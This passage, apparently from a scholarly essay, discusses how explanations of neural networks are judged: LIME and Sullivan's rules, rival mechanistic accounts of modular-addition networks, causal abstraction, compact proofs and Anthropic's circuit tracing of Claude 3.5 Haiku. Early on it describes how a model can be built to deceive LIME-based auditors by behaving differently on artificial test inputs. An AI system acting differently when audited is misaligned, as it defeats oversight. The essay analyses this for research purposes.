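LIME fails the map rule. In a 2019 comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method reached just under 85 per cent agreement with the opaque model, and LIME often did worse. LIME may pass a probabilistic version of the rule, but Sullivan thinks that even 80 per cent may be too low. A developer looking for faults might settle for a probable reason, but an applicant may want the actual one. Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests the elimination rule directly, though Slack and colleagues' results suggest that LIME doesn't reliably satisfy it.

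At the bank, LIME's model would do very well on the map rule if an auditor tested it only on artificial applications. The elimination rule is better at exposing the deception, but its result depends on how the auditor "removes" the postcode. If she replaces it with another postcode, the decision changes and the explanation fails. If she leaves it blank, a network trained to treat blanks as another sign of an artificial application will use income instead and refuse the woman again, so the explanation will pass. An explanation that lists every feature as relevant also passes, because it leaves nothing to remove, so the rule is useful only when combined with the ideal of simplicity.

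The last stage matters because most users know much less about LIME than physicists know about the gas law. The gas law misleads few people, partly because its users know where it is false. A study of the bank's applicants could test whether they realise that LIME's explanation covers only applications very similar to their own. Researchers should also judge the explanation by its purpose. Sullivan discusses methods that tell people what they could change to get a different decision. Such advice can leave out an applicant's sex, even if it influenced the network's decision most, because she can't act on it. But the advice becomes deceptive if the bank presents it as the reason for the refusal.

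Sullivan concludes that idealisation failure is common among the leading methods. She considers using several methods together as one remedy. Slack and colleagues found that a deception designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP, although deceptions designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But nobody has a settled rule for combining conflicting explanations, and too many explanations can confuse users.

SIDEs makes the warning from Mittelstadt and colleagues much easier to act on by giving researchers specific things to check. But Sullivan's example rules compare only outputs and input features. Networks A and B multiply by different steps but have identical outputs, so any explanation tested this way passes for both or fails for both. To understand how a network works, researchers need a rule about its steps.

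### Accounts of the network's own steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose such a rule in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call an account behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, which is what fidelity measures. Their version of mechanistic faithfulness is explanatory faithfulness. If an account implies values s_i for layer i, and the network's actual activations there are x_i, then the account is explanatorily faithful over a given set of inputs to the extent that s_i matches x_i at every layer.

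For the inputs (1.1, 1.1), the hidden units in network A have activations of 4.84 and 0, the squares of the inputs' sum and difference. Someone who thought network A worked like network B would expect three hidden values: 4.84, 1.21 and 1.21. This account gives the right output, 1.21, so it is behaviourally faithful, but most of its steps are wrong.

The definition is still too weak. Two units might always have the same activation on the chosen inputs, although only one is connected to the output. An account that connected the other one instead would match every activation but be wrong about what causes the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that an account's causal structure must match the network's at each stage, which would rule out such an account. To check for this match, researchers have to change one unit without changing the other.

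Researchers also need a way to tell whether the parts an account describes are real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three tests from Jacqueline Harding. Suppose a researcher thinks that a pattern of activations in the dermatologist's network represents dark colour. First, the pattern should carry information about how dark a mole is. Second, removing that information should make the network worse at its task. Third, copying the pattern from a picture of a dark mole into the network while it processes a pale one should make the network more likely to treat the pale mole as dark.

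According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, mechanistic interpretability should produce "ontic" explanations, which describe real things and not just idealisations that make a system easier to predict. These explanations should trace the causes from input to output without unexplained gaps. They don't have to give the whole truth, though, and the paper quotes Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". Someone who wants to guarantee that a system is safe may need a very precise account, while someone who wants to steer it may manage with a rougher one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore agree with Sullivan that the purpose of an explanation affects how accurate it has to be.

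Ayonrinde and Jaburi's programme also depends on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism. Its weaker form is that people can understand most of what matters to a network's behaviour. They leave the argument for it to later work. If it is false for some network, any account of that network's steps that people could grasp might have to include invented ones. By their standard, such an account might still provide useful rules of thumb, but it wouldn't be a valid mechanistic explanation.

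Kästner and Crook want researchers to study neural networks as biologists study organisms, by working out what the parts do and testing this with experiments. They give a practical reason for this. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, could classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label saying "phone" on it. A method like LIME could show that the label affected the result, but not why CLIP relied on the label instead of the apple. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found units that responded both to pictures of things and to written words. They could then easily explain the mistake and predict how CLIP would respond to other labels.

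They say LIME has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better, and they object only to treating answers to such narrow questions as an understanding of the whole system. The discovery about CLIP also left out nearly everything the network computes, but it was useful because the units really did respond in this way.

### Truth within stated limits

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) takes a position between Fleisher's and the mechanists'. Oh defends "bounded factivity", the view that an explanation need not match a model's workings perfectly but should be true within limits that its users acknowledge. Users should know where the explanation departs from the truth, say where it applies, and test its predictions.

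Oh uses this idea to answer Rudin. The simple models Rudin prefers only approximate the world, just as LIME's models only approximate a network. Oh argues that if we can accept the first kind, we can accept the second. This is a fair reply if the aim is to learn about the world. But when a bank uses a simple model to make its decisions, anyone who reads the model can see the actual reason for a refusal, even if the model is bad at predicting who will repay a loan. LIME's explanation of an opaque model may not contain the actual reason.

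Oh is mainly interested in learning about the world. The main example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Explanations of the networks led them to suspect that fat cells lay closer to the clusters of hormone-producing cells in people with the disease. They then measured the distances and confirmed this, after allowing for age, sex and body mass. The result supports Oh's claim that imperfect explanations can lead to discoveries. But because the researchers tested the hypothesis on the tissue, the finding would hold even if the explanations had misdescribed the networks. It is therefore little evidence of whether anyone understood how the networks worked.

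Oh acknowledges that the paper doesn't turn bounded factivity into measurable criteria. A limit on error can be easy to state for outputs, as it was for the multiplication proxy. A researcher can also state one for a hidden unit, for example that its activation stays within 5 per cent of some value for a certain range of inputs. But if an account includes a step that the network never performs, no margin of error makes that part of the account approximately true.

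### Omission, approximation and error about steps

An account of network A could depart from the truth in any of these ways:

- **Omission.** Someone says that the network squares the sum of the inputs, and doesn't mention that it also squares the difference.
- **Approximation.** Someone says that the network multiplies each square by about 0.2, when the correct figure is 0.25.
- **Error about steps.** Someone says that the network squares each input separately, which is what network B does.

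The omission needn't involve any false belief, but it becomes an error if the person thinks nothing is missing, because she would then expect network A to give the outputs of its broken version. People who study mechanisms face this risk too. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of mechanistic interpretability, warns that the circuits researchers identify may capture only part of a network's computation, and that it can be hard to show that a circuit is sufficient. LIME's zeros can mislead in the same way, because an explanation that gave the woman's postcode no effect would be false, not just incomplete like one that left it out.

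Whether a description is an approximation or an error about a network's steps can depend on the level of detail. Many networks can't square a number exactly because each unit can produce only a straight line with a bend in it, but a group of units can join short straight pieces into something close to the right curve. A researcher who says that the group squares its input is leaving out the pieces and approximating their combined effect, since no single unit squares anything. Saying that network A squares each input separately would be a different kind of mistake, because network A doesn't do that at any level of detail.

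The mechanists can accept most of what Fleisher says, including his claim that a model with a different algorithm can let people understand why a network gave an output. They would reject the same claim about understanding how the network works. On their view, an account of a mechanism can leave out some steps and describe the others roughly, but the network must actually perform the steps that the account includes. A non-factivist could reply that including a step the network doesn't perform is sometimes acceptable too, if it helps people grasp the rest.

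Someone who believes that network A works like network B understands a little of A's mechanism, since she is right that A squares the sum. But the false steps in her account don't contribute to that understanding, and they lead her to wrong predictions about what would happen if a unit broke. To make their case about mechanisms, non-factivists would need an account with a false step that met the parity condition, so that neither correcting the step nor leaving it out would improve people's understanding of how the network works.

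## Small networks taken apart: rival accounts of one computation

Networks A and B are made up, but researchers have found trained networks whose steps seem to have a short description. The best-studied ones add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Several teams have described this computation in different ways, so it is a good example of how an account of a mechanism can pass its tests and still be wrong.

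### Adding with waves

Modular addition is the arithmetic of clock faces. Five hours after 10 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, because 15 is 3 more than the modulus, 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to do modular addition with a modulus of 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to add them, subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

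The network is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. An attention layer combines information about the two numbers, in proportions that can depend on the numbers. The result goes to a layer of 512 hidden units, which use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. At first it only memorised the training sums. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to get nearly all the other sums right, so it must have found some general method.

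According to Nanda and colleagues, the method has three steps:

1. Turn each number into waves. For a frequency k, the number a becomes cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle.
2. Combine the waves for a and b into waves for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. Score each possible answer c by adding up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over a few frequencies.

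If c is right, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine in the sum is 1, the highest value a cosine can have. For example, if a is 60 and b is 70, the right c is 130 − 113 = 17, and a + b − c is 113. The network relied on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The last column of the table adds up the scores for all five, on the assumption that they count equally.

| Possible answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 35 | Total for the five frequencies |
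|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.998 | −0.37 | −1.97 |
| 59 | −0.69 | 0.998 | 0.12 |
| 33 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 2.59 |

A network that used only k = 1 would score 18 almost as high as 17. A higher frequency like 35 separates those two, but 59 then scores almost as high as 17. Every frequency has this problem because 113 is prime, so some wrong answer is always next to the correct one on the circle. Only a combination of frequencies puts the correct answer well ahead. With these five, the best wrong answers are 1 and 33, which score about half as much as 17.

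### Testing the account by intervention

The sum of five waves explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, which is evidence of the account's fidelity. Nanda and colleagues also looked at the hidden units and found ten patterns of activity, two for each frequency, that accounted for almost everything the hidden layer contributed to the scores. Each pattern rose and fell with a + b as the account predicts, with a fit of more than 90 per cent.

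They then changed the network and measured its loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer. The intact network had a loss of 0.00000024, while blind guessing would give about 4.7.

- When they removed the ten patterns from the hidden layer, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.
- When they kept only the ten patterns and removed everything else, the loss fell by half.
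- When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the loss rose significantly, but removing any other frequency did no harm.
- When they replaced the activations of 433 hidden units with values from simple wave formulas, the loss rose by only 3 per cent and the accuracy didn't change.

The network often did better when the researchers forced it to follow their account more closely. The account therefore leaves out some activity that slightly harms the network's performance, but it does not misdescribe the network's steps.

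Nanda and colleagues also used their account to answer a new question, which was when the circuit had formed. They measured how much the network relied on its five frequencies at each stage of training. The circuit had formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, before the sudden improvement on new sums. Someone who had only memorised the three steps couldn't have worked this out, so the result is good evidence that Nanda and colleagues understood their account.

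The tests support the first and last steps much better than the middle one. They show that the hidden layer contains waves for a + b and that the network needs them, but not how the network makes them from the waves for a and b.

### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) soon raised a problem with the middle step. Zhong, Liu and colleagues called the three-step method the Clock, because it adds two angles as a clock hand does. Its middle step has to multiply waves for a by waves for b, and they thought the attention layer did this. But they also trained networks, with a modulus of 59, in which attention gave both numbers the same constant weight. Those networks could not multiply the waves through attention, but they still learned to add.

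Zhong and colleagues proposed that these networks use another method, which they called the Pizza. On a clock face, the point halfway between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and 2 + 4 = 6. The point halfway between 9 and 9 is 9, directly opposite 3, and 9 + 9 also comes to 6 on a clock. So a network can find the answer from the line through the centre on which the midpoint lies, as long as it ignores which side of the centre the midpoint is on. This requires only averages and absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute.

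The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 4 and 10, although the sums are 12 and 2. Close to the centre, the direction of the midpoint is hard to read, so the scores are weak. In the Pizza account, the score at each frequency is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where p is the modulus. The second factor is the Clock's score, and the first shrinks it when a and b are nearly opposite. With a modulus of 113, for example, 60 + 70 and 19 + 111 both come to 17. At frequency 35, the Clock gives the answer 17 a score of 1 for both sums. The Pizza gives it 0.95 for 60 + 70 but only 0.01 for 19 + 111.

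To see which account was right, Zhong and colleagues cut their networks down to one frequency at a time. In a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula then explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. With one frequency left, this network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and its success depended on a − b, as the Pizza account predicts. With three frequencies, its accuracy was 91.4 per cent. A network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three frequencies, and its mistakes with fewer did not depend on a − b.

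Training seemed to have produced a real version of networks A and B, which give the same answers by different steps. When Zhong and colleagues adjusted the strength of attention from none to full, their measurements switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock. Only 34 per cent of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, while others used lines or more complicated curves. So even if the account by Nanda and colleagues was true of their own network, it might not be true of another network that could also add.

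### How the hidden layer works

The Pizza account still did not explain how the hidden layer turns the midpoint, which gives the network half of a + b, into waves for the whole of a + b. Zhong and colleagues tried every input and confirmed that the layer does this. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) objected in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that a complete list of inputs and outputs gives no understanding of how the layer works.

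Their own explanation starts from the fact that nearly every hidden unit responds to one main frequency and has a preferred angle φ on that frequency's circle. The unit responds most strongly when the midpoint lies in that direction, and it then supports answers at the angle 2φ. The preferred angles are spread fairly evenly round the circle. When the network adds up the units' contributions, it is doing roughly what students do when they estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. With infinitely many units, the total would be exactly

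∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t)

where φ runs once round the circle, s is the angle for half of a + b, and t is the angle for the possible answer c. The 2s on the right shows that the layer has doubled the half-sum.

A real network has only 512 units, shared among several frequencies, so the integral is an idealisation. Yip and colleagues measured its error in their main network at between 3 and 5 per cent, depending on the frequency. They therefore knew much the same things about their false model as the crane engineer knew about hers. They also trained 150 more networks. The account requires every hidden unit to have the same main frequency in its input and its output, and this was true in 100 of the 151 networks, so the account doesn't fit every network equally well.

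They also found something strange. Although attention was constant in their network, the Clock formula described its scores better than the Pizza formula did, explaining 98 per cent of the variation against 86 per cent. When they isolated the part of the hidden layer's output that depends on absolute values, the result was reversed, with 99 per cent for the Pizza and 85 per cent for the Clock. The cause was a weaker set of waves at twice each main frequency, which adds

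−cos(2πk(a − b)/p) × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

to the scores. This helps most when a and b are nearly opposite, where the Pizza is weakest. Suppose that in our example these extra waves have half the strength of the main ones. At frequency 35, the score for 17 is then 0.54 for 60 + 70 and 0.51 for 19 + 111. The two scores are now almost equal, as they would be in a Clock, although the network never takes the Clock's middle step.

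Zhong and colleagues had noticed these extra waves but thought they contributed little to the network's predictions, because the main waves alone gave the right answer 99.7 per cent of the time. They were right that the extra waves made little difference to accuracy, but anyone who chose between the two accounts by which formula better matched the scores of Yip and colleagues' network would have picked the wrong one.

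### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets people identify a number from its remainders. For instance, one group of numbers below 91 leaves 2 when divided by 7, another group leaves 5 when divided by 13, and only 44 is in both groups.

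A prime like 113 can't be split into smaller moduli in this way, but each frequency still sorts the numbers into rough groups. The nearest neighbours of 17 on the circle are 16 and 18 at frequency 1, and 59 and 88 at frequency 35. A hidden unit that responds to 17 will also respond to its neighbours at that unit's frequency, but only 17 is in the right group at every frequency.

This account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring the modulus would only double that number. McCracken and colleagues found logarithmic growth over a wide range of moduli. They also replaced hidden units with simple wave formulas in networks with one to four layers, and the networks still got every sum right under many training settings. With a modulus of 66, which does have factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact groups.

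The abstract method covers more networks than the Clock or the Pizza because it includes less detail about each. Someone who knows only this method can predict that a network will become less certain if it loses a frequency, but not whether a network with only frequency 35 left will add 19 and 111 correctly, because the method doesn't specify how the network combines a and b.

Some of the same researchers then questioned whether the Clock exists in trained networks. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues proved that if the first-layer units respond to a sum of one wave for a and one for b, and treat the two numbers alike, their activity must form either a filled disc, as the midpoints of a Pizza do, or the surface of a doughnut. It can't form the circle that a Clock needs. They also found a disc in both the Clock and the Pizza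 networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published. Among hundreds of other networks with a modulus of 59, those with ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable from those with constant attention. They concluded that networks could use a Clock in theory but don't naturally learn to.

This is strong evidence about the published Clock network, because the team examined the same set of weights. It is weaker evidence about the original network with a modulus of 113, because the team extended the conclusion to that network without taking it apart again. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the networks' outputs still need an explanation. The extra waves that Yip and colleagues found may explain them, since such waves can make a network that works with midpoints produce scores like a Clock's.

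In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (February 2026), He, Wang and colleagues say that earlier work had not fully explained how the units' contributions combine. They trained networks with 512 hidden units, no attention and a modulus of 23. Each unit gives a noisy signal, but the units at each frequency have evenly spread angles, so the noise cancels out much as it does in a majority vote. For most of their mathematics they pretend that the units square their inputs, although the networks in their experiments mainly used ReLU. Squaring the sum of a wave for a and a wave for b produces a wave for a + b and also, at half the strength, waves for a + a and b + b. For the sum 3 + 5, such a network would score 8 highest but also raise the scores of 6 and 10.

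Other recent work has found similar methods in different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports waves and trigonometric identities in a network that does its sums with images. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) deals with modular multiplication, which had seemed much more complicated than addition because the networks appeared to use every frequency. The pattern is simpler if we reorder the numbers. With a modulus of 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then they repeat. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, we can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers listed numbers by their exponents, they found that the network used only a few frequencies and multiplied by adding exponents. So researchers who can't find a short account of a network may just be describing it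 in the wrong terms.

The table shows how the main claims about addition have fared.

| Claim | Later findings | Present standing |
|---|---|---|
| Networks score answers with waves at a few frequencies (Nanda and colleagues) | Later teams found waves in several other designs, though some networks use all the frequencies | True of many networks |
| They make the waves for a + b by multiplying waves for a and b (Nanda and colleagues) | Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found midpoints even in a supposed Clock | Probably false, but not settled for the original network |
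| The account covers the whole algorithm (Nanda and colleagues) | Yip and colleagues had to explain how a hidden layer makes the waves | Incomplete |
| Attention decides which of two algorithms a network learns (Zhong and colleagues) | Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found nearly identical first layers | Probably false of the algorithm, though the outputs do differ |
| The extra waves matter little (Zhong and colleagues) | Yip and colleagues found that they change the pattern of scores | True of accuracy only |
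| All these networks use one method (McCracken and colleagues) | Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found two shapes, one a flattened version of the other | True, if at all, at a coarser level |

### Matching an algorithm to a network

When researchers say that a network carries out an algorithm, they often mean that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It must be possible to match each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network, so that changing the variable always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part. Suppose a researcher thinks that some part of a network that adds numbers holds the sum. She runs the network on 60 + 70 and then on 20 + 30, and copies the activity of that part from the second run into the first. If she is right, the network should answer 50.

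The matching part need not be a single unit. Researchers usually look for weighted sums of many activations, like the ten patterns in the network with a modulus of 113. These matchings are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a sufficiently complicated matching can map any network to any algorithm. Every algorithm would then pass the test, including ones that have nothing to do with how the network works.

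A lookup table shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose a network that adds two numbers has slightly different activity for each of the 12,769 possible pairs. A researcher could make a table that matches each network state with the values her preferred algorithm's variables would have for that pair. When she wants to change a variable in the algorithm, she can use the table to find a network state that happens to produce the answer the algorithm predicts. Her algorithm will pass every test, but only because the table supplies the matching states.

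The obvious remedy is to allow only linear matchings, but this would lead a researcher to reject a true account of any network that stores information in some other way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them in layered, non-linear "onion" representations, although nobody had yet found a variable stored like this in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues call the problem a dilemma because, without the restriction to linear matchings, we have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in exchange for a better match.

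Their result is a serious problem for the view that passing intervention tests is enough to make an account true. It is less of a problem for the work on modular addition, where the researchers can write down simple matchings. The matching is part of the account, so an account that needs a table of 12,769 entries to connect an algorithm to a network isn't simple. How simple the matching has to be is still partly a matter of judgement.

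### When two accounts pass the same tests

Even with simple matchings, more than one account of a network may pass the tests. Méloux and colleagues (2025) ask in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether mechanistic interpretability is identifiable, that is, whether its tests pick out a single account. A tiny network is enough to show that these tests may not.

Suppose a network determines whether exactly one of two switches is on. One hidden unit outputs the number of switches that are on. The other outputs 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. The network subtracts twice the second unit's output from the first's, and outputs yes if the result is more than one half.

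| Switches on | Counting unit | Unit for "both" | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

We could say that the network counts the switches that are on and subtracts 2 if both are. We could also say that it checks whether at least one switch is on and whether both are, and outputs yes if the first is true and the second is false. To test these accounts, a researcher can copy either unit's activation from one run into another. This gives six combinations of activations, and both accounts correctly predict the network's output for all six. For example, if both switches are on but she copies in the 0 that the unit for "both" has when both switches are off, the network outputs yes, as both accounts imply.

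The test rules out some accounts, such as the idea that the hidden layer stores the state of the left switch and later compares it with the right one. The hidden units behave in exactly the same way whichever switch is on, so they can't store the left switch's state. The test can't distinguish between the other two accounts because it covers only the final yes or no. A researcher who checked the result before the network turned it into an answer would sometimes find a 2, which only the counting account predicts.

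Both surviving accounts are also true. The counting unit is active exactly when at least one switch is on, so the second account is a less detailed version of the first.

It is often harder to tell whether two descriptions agree in this way, as in the argument over the Clock and the Pizza. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, say that researchers still have no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They propose comparing networks without first describing the algorithm in either. They count two interpretations as equivalent if all the networks that could implement them are equivalent, and they estimate this from how similar the networks' internal representations are. Such a method could help settle whether two adding networks work in the same way, but it would not explain how they work.

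### Turning an account into a proof

A good account should be short as well as accurate, and the lookup table suggests that its length should include everything it depends on. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to measure length and accuracy together. They trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers, then used accounts of how the networks worked to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy.

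Running such a network on every possible input proves exactly how accurate it is. This proof requires no understanding of the network, but it is very long. Someone who knows how the network works can make it much shorter, for instance by showing with one calculation that a whole group of inputs must give the right answer. Where their account is rough or mistaken, they have to assume the worst about the weights it doesn't explain, so they can only guarantee a lower accuracy. A good account should therefore lead to a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the real one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a test of both the accuracy and the simplicity of an account.

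Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding the mechanism better makes proofs shorter, and that researchers can use the strength of a proof's guarantee to grade how faithful an account is. A proof based on a lookup table with an entry for every input is no shorter than running the network on every input, so under this method such a table rightly doesn't count as understanding.

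Yip and colleagues applied the same idea to modular addition. With a modulus of 59 there are 3,481 sums, and checking the hidden layer on all of them takes roughly 230 million multiplications. Their integral let them calculate an upper limit on the layer's error in a number of steps that grows only in proportion to the number of weights, roughly 70,000. But the limit they proved was 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3 to 5 per cent.

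The integral may still be a good account of the layer despite the gap, because some of the errors cancel out and Yip and colleagues had no quick way to prove how much. Gross and colleagues met a similar obstacle, which they call compounding structureless errors. Suppose a hundred small errors each move a score up or down by 0.01 at random. Together they will usually come to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way and adding up to 1. A bigger network would have many more of these errors. Gross and colleagues tested only one-layer networks, which lacked the kind of hidden layer that Yip and colleagues studied, and they couldn't shorten the proof much for one part of those networks.

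The method also cannot always show which account is better. If one account leads to a shorter proof and another to a stronger guarantee, we still have to decide which matters more, as we did with grasp and fit in Baumberger's account of understanding.

### Factivity with more than one account

Truth can still matter to understanding when several accounts of a network pass the same tests and nobody can pick out the true one, because more than one may be true. Both accounts of the switches are true, and a person who knows either has some understanding of the network. If McCracken and colleagues are right, something similar holds for their abstract method and the more detailed accounts of how each network adds. A factivist has no reason to insist on a single level of description.

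Other accounts do conflict. A network that averages the waves for a and b, and never multiplies them, isn't a Clock. Someone who accepted the Clock in 2023 had good evidence for it, since it had passed several tests. But if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right about these networks, she was wrong about how they combine two numbers. We can keep factivity and say that her account was well justified but partly false. She understood that the network used waves and which frequencies it needed, but misunderstood one step.

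Gordon's test is based on how much an error harms a person's reasoning, so whether this mistake was central depends on what she wanted to know. The Clock leads to correct predictions about the network's answers and about which frequencies it needs, but to badly wrong predictions about 19 + 111 in a midpoint network with only one frequency left. The same false belief can therefore be peripheral to understanding which frequencies the network needs and central to understanding how it adds.

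Two accounts might also agree about every possible intervention on the network, including those on its smallest parts, and then it is hard to see how they could still differ. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski measure understanding by correct what-if inferences, so on their view both accounts would give the same understanding. A factivist could add that what a person understands through either account is whatever the two have in common.

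Non-factivists need a false step that meets the parity condition, and none of this yet provides one. The Clock's multiplication was false, if the later work is right, and for a while it helped people make sense of the network. But it doesn't meet the condition, because we can replace it with the midpoint, which is no harder to understand and gives better predictions. We can also leave the step out and say only that the network somehow turns waves for a and b into waves for a + b. That account is less satisfying than a complete one, but it is true and keeps everything that Nanda and colleagues had tested well.

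The squaring units of He and colleagues make a better case. No ReLU unit squares its input, but squaring makes it easy to see how a layer can turn two waves into a wave for their sum. The integral for ReLU units is more accurate but harder to follow. Someone who can follow both is in the same position as the physicist who knows the virial expansion, because she can see from the integral why the squaring version gets the main result right. Without the squaring version, someone who can't follow the integral would have no explanation. She can still find out where the squaring version goes wrong, because a modulus of 23 gives only 529 sums and she can run the real network on all of them.

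## Large language models studied through simplified replacements

Researchers can check a simplified account of a network that adds two numbers by running the network on every possible sum. They can't do this with a large language model, a transformer trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, because there is no end to the texts people might give it. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have built a more readable substitute for part of such a model and studied how the substitute works. Two papers from March 2025 describe this method. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method and tests it, largely on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released commercially in October 2024.

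### Replacing hidden units with features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its reply one token at a time. Attention layers move information between tokens, and layers of hidden units process the information at each token separately. The hidden units are hard to interpret because each typically responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers think this happens because the model has to represent more concepts than it has units. For example, a model with two units could represent three concepts by activating only the first unit for cats, only the second for taxes, and both for Paris. As long as only one concept comes up at a time, the two activations together show which it is, but each unit responds to two of the three concepts.

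Anthropic's researchers replace these units with a much larger number of features. A feature is an artificial unit that is rarely active and, ideally, responds to one thing that people can recognise, such as the state of Texas. To find features, the researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the hidden units. For each layer ℓ it calculates

a_ℓ = g(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1ℓ a_1 + D_2ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓℓ a_ℓ

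Here x_ℓ is the information that reaches layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature activations there, and g sets every value below a threshold to zero. E and D are tables of weights. The result, ŷ_ℓ, estimates y_ℓ, the real output of that layer's hidden units. In the second formula, a feature in layer 1 can contribute directly to the estimates for all later layers.

Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and y, plus a penalty for having many active features. The first term makes the estimates accurate and the second keeps them readable. Baumberger left the question of how much fit to give up for grasp to intuitive judgement. Here the researchers have to answer it with a number, because they choose the size of the penalty.

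The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token, and its estimates had an average error of 21.7 per cent. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active at each token, and an error of 11.5 per cent.

Ameisen and colleagues then ran the 18-layer model with the features in place of its hidden units. Its most likely next token was the same as the original's in 50 per cent of cases. This is much better than it may sound, because they had left out the easiest cases, where the original was more than 80 per cent confident, and a model has many thousands of tokens to choose from. But the substitute predicted a different token in the other half of these cases, so we cannot simply assume that the original works the same way.

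### A graph for a single prompt

The researchers therefore make a corrected copy for each prompt, or input text, that they want to study. They run the original model on the prompt and record three things:

- **Error terms.** At every layer and token, they note the difference between the hidden units' real output and the features' estimate, and add it back in.
- **Attention patterns.** They record how much each token draws on each earlier one, and keep those proportions fixed.
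- **Scaling factors.** The model repeatedly divides its activations by a measure of their overall size. They keep these divisors fixed too.

The corrected copy produces exactly the same output as the original on this prompt because the researchers have added whatever was missing, so the match is no evidence that the copy works as the original does. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to an approximation that is exact at one point and gets worse further away, like the linear proxy for multiplication.

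Once the attention patterns and scaling factors are fixed, the total input to each feature is a sum. An earlier feature with activation a, connected to the later one by weight w, contributes a × w. The researchers draw these contributions as arrows in an attribution graph, which runs from the tokens of the prompt, through the features and error terms, to the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the least influential parts of the graph, and the researchers group similar features by hand and label each group.

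The figures for one prompt, in which the 18-layer model had to complete an acronym, show how this simplification works. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the graph's important parts comes from features that remain in the graph.

| Items left in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

By default the program would stop at 55. Someone could study a graph of that size in an afternoon, but almost a third of what drives it is missing.

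Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features combine with features for naming a capital to activate features for saying "Austin". A more direct path also links Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

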